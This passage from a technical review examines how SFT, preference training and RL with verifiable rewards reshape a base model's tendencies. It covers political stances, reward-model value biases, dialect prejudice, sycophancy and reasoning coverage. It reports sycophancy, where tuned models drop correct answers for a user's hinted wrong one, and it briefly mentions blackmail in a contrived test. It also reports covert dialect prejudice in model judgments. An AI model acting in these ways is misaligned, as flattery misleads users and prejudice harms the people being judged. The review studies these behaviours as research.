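| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A rise of 0.27 is hardly minimal when the most prominent shift during SFT was 0.38. DPO also changed the model's stance more than this table shows, because neutral answers fell by 0.10 to 0.13 and mostly turned into opposition. It would be fairer to say that SFT sets most of the stance and preference training adjusts it than to say there is "no drift".

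In both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, which would explain why preference training didn't do more. A reward learned from such pairs is unlikely to differ much between stances, and when two responses have equal rewards, their relative odds stay as they were after SFT. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They then labeled either all the supportive responses or all the opposing ones as preferred.

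On immigration, DPO with supportive labels raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a supportive answer by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. With opposing labels, DPO moved the model toward opposition but did not make opposition its main stance. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to DPO's gradient, which they say is strongest when the reference model already finds the preferred response likely. The odds rule is a simpler explanation. If training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by 10, a stance that starts at 30% ends at 81%, while one that starts at 3% ends at 24%.

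PPO barely changed the model's stance, with shifts of 0.00 under supportive labels and −0.02 under opposing ones. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did allow larger shifts. But even with the penalty, the target shifts when the reward clearly favors one stance. So either the reward model hardly distinguished the two stances relative to β, or PPO stopped well short of its target, and the results don't show which.

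In DPO, a smaller β moves the optimum further from the reference model, because fitting a given preference requires a change in log-odds proportional to 1/β. The paper describes the opposite, with smaller values keeping the model closer to the reference. A short run could still behave that way, since the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to β and training at a small β may start slowly.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* supports the same conclusion about SFT in much larger models. It compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two sets behaved similarly in ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful requests, in cheating on a programming task and on 50,000 real user prompts, so reinforcement learning apparently added little to these traits. The paper limits its claim to Gemini, and the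 experiment does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering bad examples out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits the team studied include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. A trait that survives filtering could come from the base model, or from examples that convey it in a way the filter doesn't recognize.

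Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model outweighs the instruction data, whereas Bhatia and colleagues found that the instruction data quickly set a model's stances. These results are consistent if instruction data mainly affect the traits they bear on. Many conversations in the data contain a view about immigration or a refusal to give one. Hardly any show a model how to react to an irrelevant number in a budget question, so little in the data would change the base model's tendencies there.

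### Reward models have a base model too

Developers usually make a reward model out of an existing language model, so the reward term may carry over some of that model's biases along with information about what people prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the original language model remains in the reward scores.

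An earlier study by some of the same researchers used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model made from Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one made from Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' word lists for two broad dimensions of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends". The researchers took ten reward models from high on a public leaderboard, six made from Llama and four from Gemma, and had them score these words as answers to 54 versions of the question. Half asked for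 the best thing and half for the worst.

When scoring words as the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The difference is relative, because both groups favored communion words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in that top ten, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

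A second word list, for five moral themes, gave less consistent results. As answers to the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, this difference reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, which suggests that something other than moral approval affects these scores.

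Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. They also applied DPO's implied reward to the two families. If p and q are the probabilities Gemma and Llama give to a word, log(q/p) is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, up to scale and a constant. Taken raw, this quantity mostly picks out junk. A token with probability 10⁻²⁰ in one model and 10⁻¹² in the other has a log ratio of 18, though neither model would ever produce it. They therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

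½·(p + q)·( log q − log p ).

To check the weighted score, researchers trained a version of Gemma to favor ten words about authority, and the score recovered all ten. Applied to Gemma and Llama, the score ranked "Freedom" first of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with model size.

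The difference in the reward models could also have arisen because developers treated the two families differently. To test whether the base model was the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the beginning, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons. Changing the dataset made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, which was mostly gone with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

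Two results suggest that 100,000 comparisons are not always enough to remove the base model's influence. Reward models made from Qwen2.5-3B leaned toward communion even more strongly than those made from Gemma, and they still differed from the Llama-based models after 106,000 comparisons, the largest amount tested. Two publicly available reward models, one made from Gemma and one from Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. This second result is weaker evidence than the amount of data suggests, because the developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues' runs may also have kept more of the base model than usual, since they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

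### Counting the prior twice

In Bayesian terms, the evidence is not independent of the prior. A simple model shows how this could matter. Suppose a reward model's score is h, the part that comes from human raters, plus a small multiple c of the log-probability that the base model gives to the response. If the reference model is close to the same base model, the target becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^(1 + c/β)·exp( h(x,y)/β ).

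The prior's exponent is now 1 + c/β. If raters like two answers equally and the prior odds are 3 to 1, then with c = 0.05 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 1.5 and the odds grow to 5.2 to 1. At β = 0.01, the exponent is 6 and the odds reach 729 to 1. Lowering β would normally leave the odds between equally liked answers unchanged, but here it amplifies the base model's existing preference. Regularizers that weaken the KL penalty's pull toward the prior would not remove this second influence of the prior.

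The values of c here are invented, and a real reward model may not follow such a simple rule. Christian and colleagues showed that reward scores resemble the base model's preferences for certain words, mostly in one-word answers. They did not train a language model with their reward models, so the effect on an assistant is still an inference.

Some evidence about trained models comes from Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, a paper that also circulated under the title "Inside you are many wolves". They borrowed a psychological model of polite speech. A speaker tastes a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and chooses among eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The probability of each description rises exponentially with its total utility,

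U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre,

where the three parts reward telling the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing". From a language model's choices, one can work backward to the weights ω, and to a number φ that describes the balance it projects, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

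Murthy and colleagues trained every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The weights the models placed on information, kindness and appearances changed most in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, pushed both models toward information, and HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, pushed them toward kindness. But the starting model had a larger and more lasting influence than the feedback. Across datasets and algorithms, Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama and a lower one on appearances.

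Developers had already instruction-tuned both starting models, although Murthy and colleagues call them base models and attribute the difference to pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that differences between two finished chat models survive further training, but not whether those differences came from pretraining or earlier post-training.

The number φ was an exception. With DPO, Qwen moved almost to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced, but with PPO all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7. The PPO runs all used ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 and one of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested. Perhaps ArmoRM pulled the Qwen models toward Llama's balance. One reward model isn't enough to tell, but repeating the runs with one based on Qwen or Gemma would directly test whether a reward model passes its base model's values to the model it trains.

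### Dialect, from the prior and from the reward

Prejudice about dialect can be hard to trace to one source. In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English. The methods relied on toxicity data in which harmless text in the dialect was often labeled toxic, so using the data to reduce toxicity introduced another harm.

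Today's reward models show a related weakness. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used rules to translate about 1,800 prompts, with their preferred and rejected responses, into African American English, then tested 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 matched the recorded preferences less often on the translated text. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a reward model correctly scored refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN above revealing it when the request was in mainstream English, but scored revealing it higher when the request was in dialect.

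It is less clear whether reward models penalize African American English itself. All 17 scored the mainstream version of the machine-translated responses higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs from human writers, six scored the mainstream English higher, nine scored the African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated part of the translation method as only moderately natural, so the reward models may have been penalizing unnatural text rather than the dialect. The results on human-written pairs are also uncertain, because Mire and colleagues had to score them without a prompt. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is stronger, but that loss could come from the raters, the comparisons or the underlying language models.

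*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that prejudice also survives in the prior. It adapts a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speaker. Here, a language model is given a tweet, such as one ending "they be feelin too real" or its mainstream equivalent "they feel too real", and predicts what the writer is like. Race is never mentioned, so when the tweets match in meaning, any difference in the predictions comes from the dialect.

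Twelve language models, including GPT-2, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any that psychologists had recorded for African Americans since their surveys began in the 1930s. In the older models, the strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in a hypothetical murder trial.

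When asked about African Americans directly, the same models were far more positive. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the strongest associations were all positive when the models were asked directly, but all negative when they were prompted with dialect. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5. Human feedback made the open stereotypes weaker and more favorable but did not improve the hidden ones that appeared in response to dialect.

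Hofmann and colleagues are right that human feedback exacerbates the discrepancy between the two kinds of stereotype, but the discrepancy grew because the open stereotypes improved, not because the hidden prejudice got worse. The odds rule predicts this result. Raters notice and reject an openly racist answer, so the reward model learns to penalize it. They seldom see two responses that differ only in what they assume about a writer's dialect, so nothing in the reward opposes the prior there. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is consistent with this account but can't prove it, because the two models may differ in other ways.

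Newer models still show the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three post-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model) to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the difference grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants.

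Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias even worse, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to earlier work. But in that earlier work, Hofmann and colleagues' direct questions named African Americans, while the later prompts named only the dialect and deliberately avoided mentioning any group of people. Post-training may have taught models to be careful about race but not about labels such as "African-American Vernacular English".

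The later study did not test base models, so it shows that the prejudice is present after post-training but not how it got there. When Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score, the bias shrank for several traits in separate ratings, but not consistently in side-by-side ones. As with the stances on immigration, training that addressed the bias directly seems to have helped, but the change did not fully carry over to a slightly different question.

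### Sycophancy, which most base models lack

Some biases of finished assistants are almost absent from the models they came from. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misleading hint makes a model abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. In the most familiar case, called sycophancy, the user says the answer is probably C. Other hints include an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier reply in which the model seems to have already chosen C. A model "flips" when it answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted wrong answer with it.

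| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, tuned model (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model almost never changed a correct answer after seeing the hint. These are counts, not rates, and they may exaggerate the contrast because a base model may answer fewer questions correctly without the hint, leaving fewer answers that could flip. Gupta and colleagues also give rates for OLMo-2, where the base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it could answer and the SFT version on 57.7%.

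A base model might ignore hints because it doesn't understand that it is in a conversation, so Gupta and colleagues looked for the bias inside the networks. They fed the base model the prompts on which the tuned model had flipped or resisted, and tried to tell the two groups apart from the base model's activations. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one, so 0.5 means guessing. As a control, they repeated the test without the hints to see how much of any difference came from the questions alone.

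For hints other than the user's suggestion, the base models averaged 0.54 with the hint and 0.52 without it, so the hint made almost no difference. With the user's suggestion, they reached 0.70, compared with 0.54 without it, while the tuned models reached 0.83. The base models represented the user's opinion in a way that partly predicted later capitulation, even though they rarely acted on it. Sycophancy itself seems to come partly from pretraining, while the other weaknesses look more like products of post-training.

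Gupta and colleagues compared the checkpoints that OLMo-2's developers released after each training stage, and found that by far the largest increase in sycophancy came with SFT, before any preference training. The direction in the network's activations that separates prompts where the model flipped its answer from prompts where it resisted was also nearly in place by then, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the direction in the final model. These results count against the common explanation that sycophancy comes from the reward because raters like it when a model agrees with them. They cover only one series of models and one type of test, with single-letter answers and no written reasoning, so raters may still be responsible elsewhere. But in this case, a KL penalty that kept the later model close to its SFT reference would have helped to preserve the sycophancy.

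Learning to follow instructions may be part of the cause, since a model that learns to rely on the user's text could also come to rely on the user's mistakes. However, most of the hints are not instructions, and each has its own direction in the activations, with overlaps that vary from one family to another. A single increase in attention to context would not easily produce that pattern, although Gupta and colleagues do not rule out broader changes in how tuned models use the text they are given.

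Qwen showed the opposite result. Its base model flipped about one and a half times as often as its tuned version, so in that family the susceptibility predated post-training, which if anything reduced it. Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Post-training may therefore have introduced the susceptibility in an earlier generation, whose text then passed it on to the next through pretraining, but comparing finished checkpoints cannot confirm this.

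## Can post-training add abilities the base model lacks?

A solution with zero probability in the base model also has zero probability in the reweighted target, whatever its reward. If real training worked this way, post-training could make an assistant more reliable at what the base model sometimes does, but could not teach it to do anything the base model never does. Researchers have debated this mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution of a mathematics problem.

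### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 0.1% and its pass@1000 is about 63%. Researchers use pass@k with a large k to test a model's support because it reveals solutions that the model can produce but rarely does.

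Two models can rank differently on a benchmark's average pass@k depending on k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, while a trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. The trained model leads at pass@1, 45% to 1%, but trails at pass@256, 50% to 92%.

The test can err in both directions. A thousand failures do not show that a model's probability of success is zero, because a model with a success rate of 0.001 fails 1,000 times in a row 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.003 does so about 5% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore uses the term "effective" support, which depends on how many samples one draws and how. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Random guessing among 1,000 possible answers also has a success rate of 0.001, and would solve 63% of problems given 1,000 attempts at each, without any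 reasoning.

### The claim that RLVR only reweights

In 2025, Yue and colleagues used pass@k to argue that RLVR does not give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that they found training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k, across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Given enough attempts, the base model solved more problems than its trained version. Wu and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds the same year that a model that learns only from its own samples cannot reinforce a solution to which it gives zero probability.

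ProRL, also from 2025, supplied the main opposing evidence. It reported that after much longer training than usual, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. The disagreement is about limits relative to a particular base model, not to human ability, since post-trained models solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026.

### Why the formula does not settle the matter

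The formula for π* does not predict the loss that Yue and colleagues measured. With pass/fail rewards, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which raises every nonzero success rate and therefore pass@k at every k. At β = 0.1, a success rate of 0.1% becomes 96%. Zhou concludes that the loss must come from training on a finite number of samples, not from the exact optimum.

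The formula also allows reweighting to produce what most people would call a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 12 steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. The full solution has a probability of 10⁻¹², so nobody would ever see it, yet at β = 0.03 the exact target produces it 99.7% of the time. In practice, the abilities a model gains depend on which improbable solutions the training run can find.

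Real runs also depart from the formula. Many drop the KL penalty, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) notes, and then only the starting point ties the trained model to the base model. In other runs, such as Xu and colleagues' best programming run, the reference model follows the model being trained, so the original prior has less and less influence.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. If practice on easier problems raised the model's accuracy on each of the hard problem's 12 steps from 10% to 95%, the model would solve that problem 54% of the time, even if it had never sampled a solution to it during training. Practice on some problems can also make a model worse at others.

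### How training loses problems the base model could solve

GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt in the group fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, and according to Zhou, they can make a rare correct solution even rarer before training rewards it.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level mathematics problems, with three runs per method. The remedy in the last row first samples eight answers from the base model for each problem. If none is correct, training on that problem ignores the reward and applies only a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the base model.

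| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the selective KL penalty | 29.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

The loss from ordinary GRPO is small here and appears only at 256 attempts, although all three runs ended below the base model. The gain from the remedy is clearer. In a single comparison run, a KL penalty applied to every problem brought pass@256 to 70.3% but lowered pass@1 slightly, so constraining the model this broadly seems to have reduced the benefit of training.

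In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They tested the model before and after training on 976 problems from three other benchmarks, counting a problem as solvable if any of 256 attempts succeeded. The base model could solve 711 of them. After training, the model could solve 38 of the other 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the original 711.

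| Correct samples out of 256 | Problems gained (samples after training) | Problems lost (samples before training) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Yuan and colleagues interpret the gains as new reasoning ability that the larger losses hide, but the evidence for the losses is stronger. If training had changed nothing, luck in sampling would produce about as many gains as losses in each row, so the surplus of losses is real, while many of the 38 gains could be luck. The three strongest gains are less likely to be luck. If a problem's success rate had not changed and the two tests together produced five correct samples, all five would come from the later test only about 3% of the time.

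The paper's explanation is "overtraining". If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. More training on that problem can make the model solve it more reliably, but the model can already solve it. On two of the benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

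That explains why most updates do not widen coverage, but not why they shrink it. Raising the success rate on one problem does not lower that problem's pass@256. The lost problems came from benchmarks outside the training set, so training must have lowered the model's success rate on them through the shared weights.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a version that updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so these problems still produced a training signal, which lowered the probability of the wrong answers the model had tried. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then developed a method that gives most of the weight to such problems and none to problems the model solves in at least half of its attempts.

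| pass@256 | Base model | Basic policy gradient | Weighted toward unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the first two benchmarks, the method kept the base model's coverage and added almost nothing to it. The gain on AIME 2025 is larger, but it amounts to three of 30 problems and comes from one training run per method.

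### When coverage grows

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@k up to 1,024 attempts on several kinds of task. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle not included in the training, the same model improved on both measures, with pass@1 rising from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

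The BoxNet figures show how uneven a base model's ability can be. In 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, the base model never solved about two-thirds of them. If its 3.8% success rate had been the same on every puzzle, pass@1024 would have been practically 100%. After training on mathematics alone, the model could solve at least some of the puzzles the base model had never solved.

Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned, also gained coverage on BoxNet after the same training, although its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training data reversed the direction of its coverage change on a programming benchmark. No single rule about how RLVR affects coverage fits all of these results.

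Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training. For 240 questions, they took 16 responses from each version, had a language model describe the strategy in each response, and grouped the descriptions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a binary search.

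The base model may already use a strategy that doesn't appear in a sample of 16 of its responses. A strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples, and a second sample of 16 would also contain some strategies that the first did not.

In fact, Cheng and colleagues' theory explains growing coverage without any new strategies. They model a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training on one set of problems favors the strategies that worked there, and the preference spreads to a new problem according to how similar the network's features for the two problems are. In the limit of a very small β, the trained model chooses strategies for the new problem as the base model would, but only from the favored set:

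P(valid strategy) = π0(valid and favored) / π0(favored).

Suppose only exhaustive search can solve a new puzzle, and the base model tries it 0.1% of the time. If training restricts the model to search and one other strategy, which the base model uses 0.9% of the time, the trained model tries search 10% of the time. Assuming the model carries out the search correctly, pass@1024 rises from 64% to nearly 100%. If training excludes search, pass@1024 falls to zero. This looks like ordinary conditioning on a filter, except that training on other problems determined the filter.

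### Solutions assembled from smaller pieces

With a commercial or open model, nobody can be sure that a solution was missing from pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on an invented grammar. Each of the grammar's 20 symbols can expand into certain strings, and each string contracts back into its symbol, so "dff" might contract into "b". They pretrained the network on random chains of single expansions and contractions.

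They then used GRPO to teach the network to reduce a long string to one target symbol. The reward checked the format and the final symbol, but not whether the steps in between were valid. On the harder problems, a solution using only single contractions would exceed the 256-token limit, so the network needed a shortcut.

Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could classify every step. At first the successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. Later the network began to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", where the rules would first turn "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". After about 12,500 training iterations, these valid shortcuts outnumbered single steps. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained network solved such problems within 16 attempts.

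Fine-tuning a network on its own correct solutions worked less well than GRPO. The network improved faster at first but then leveled off. A solution with a correct final answer can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation trains the network to repeat that step too. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it suppresses the kinds of steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

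The shortcuts still depended on pretraining. They appeared earlier and more often when the pretraining data contained long runs of contractions. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the overall share of contractions the same but broke up the runs, the network developed far fewer shortcuts. Training with rewards built the new procedures from sequences of steps that the network had already seen in pretraining.

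In a repeat of the test, Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits. SFT first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. On four levels of 40 circuits each, all too long for that method, the SFT model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the respective levels within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, a shortcut that training had never required.

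These results are the best evidence against the view that RLVR only brings out complete solutions the base model already samples. However, they depend on the length limit. The SFT model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, and with a higher limit it might have solved some of the longer ones step by step. Training added a more efficient method, which matters most when length is limited.

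Qu's experiment shows when this kind of assembly fails. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu taught small models each operation separately, then used GRPO on problems that required two to four operations in sequence, with both operations included. Some models also saw a few worked combinations before GRPO. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

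| Training before GRPO | pass@1 before → after | pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The first model performed each operation almost perfectly but never combined them, so GRPO had nothing to reward. A hundred examples of worked combinations were enough to change that. Qwen2.5-1.5B behaved the same way, but Gemma-3-1B went from no successes on the test problems to a pass@1 of 47.6% without seeing any worked combinations. According to Qu's logs, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before GRPO. That is roughly one success in 20,000 attempts, which may have been enough to start the learning.

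The two studies are consistent with each other. Abdulsalam and colleagues included problems that the network could already sometimes solve, so it could learn shortcuts on those and use them on harder ones. Qu's Qwen models had no such starting point. Both studies used small models and artificial tasks, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens when a company trains a large model on real mathematics.

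### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes theoretically how hard it is to reach a solution that the base model almost never produces. The paper studies a simplified language model whose internal features are fixed, so training changes only the last layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for anything else.

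If the base model gives the correct response a probability of α, the number of answers the program has to check grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. The paper counts a prompt as within the base model's support if 1/α grows no faster than a polynomial in N, which keeps the number of checks polynomial too. If the base model does hardly better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with N. For a response of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, random guessing succeeds about once in 5 × 10¹⁹² attempts.

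The average success rate can hide this barrier. To bring the average error below ε, training needs the base model to do reasonably well on all but a share ε of the prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with the likelihood quantile, the value of the probability α exceeded on all but the worst share ε of prompts. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm that uses only final rewards can do much better than policy gradients. Better pretraining does not easily remove the barrier either, because in the worst case a method with too few examples to reach error ε by itself also does no better than guessing on the hardest prompts.

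If a checker rewards each token that keeps the response on track, the model can search for one correct token at a time. The amount of search needed then grows roughly with N times the vocabulary size, which is 4,096 in the example. In a simulation with 32 groups of prompts, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² in four groups. Training with final rewards left those four near zero, while rewarding each token raised their average.

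The barrier describes Qu's Qwen models well, but Abdulsalam and colleagues' network overcame an apparent barrier with final rewards alone. The two results are compatible because the theorem is about the worst case, and success on easy problems may teach a network what it needs for hard ones. The model in the theorem also cannot change its internal features, and real problems usually have many correct solutions, whose probabilities add up. The theorem therefore shows that final rewards cannot always overcome a weak base model, but not which real tasks are out of reach.

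### Can sharpening replace the reward?

Another way to test what RLVR adds is to leave out the reward. Sharpening raises the base model's probabilities to a power α greater than 1 and rescales them:

π_sharp(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^α.

This α is unrelated to the probability in the previous subsection. At α = 4, the probabilities of two answers change from 60% and 40% to 84% and 16%. KL-regularized training with the base model's own log-probability as the reward produces the same distribution, so sharpening adds no outside information about which answers are correct.

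Sharpening whole responses differs from lowering the temperature, a common setting that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose 60% of responses start with one opening, which has ten equally likely endings, and 40% start with another, which has only one. At α = 2, token-by-token sharpening raises the first opening's probability to 69%. Sharpening whole responses lowers it to 18%, because each complete response with that opening has a probability of only 6%, compared with 40% for the single response with the second opening.

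In 2025, Karan and Du introduced power sampling, which approximates the sharpened distribution by repeatedly proposing changes to part of a response and accepting or rejecting them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite Karan and Du's result that this can match or outperform RL without training. If that held generally, much of what RLVR appears to teach would already be present in the probabilities the base model assigns to responses.

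Mittal and colleagues compared ordinary sampling, power sampling, and RL with a reward for correct answers on three small models. On easier mathematics benchmarks, power sampling did better than ordinary sampling and sometimes came close to RL. On harder competition problems, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, while RL did best and also improved pass@k.

One experiment used RL to train models toward the most probable responses. The best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% on a standard mathematics benchmark, but accuracy had fallen to 19.6% by the end of training. RL with the reward for correct answers finished at 66.9%.

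Accuracy fell because of response length. Every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short responses tend to be more probable. A solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, is about 37 times less likely than a reply of ten tokens at 50% each. When Mittal and colleagues removed this advantage by scoring responses at a fixed length, the final accuracy was 60.0%. The sharpening objective kept improving while accuracy fell, so the problem was the target and not the optimizer. They suggest that sharpening at inference time helps mainly because it has too little computation to reach its target.

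All three models had already been through post-training, so sharpening may have had less to gain than it would on a base model. The comparison also can't show that RL adds new abilities, because RL can outperform sharpening by reweighting answers the model could already give. If the wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, sharpening makes the wrong answer more likely, whereas a reward for correctness at β = 0.1 raises the right answer's probability above 99.9%. The reward supplies information that the base model's probabilities lack.

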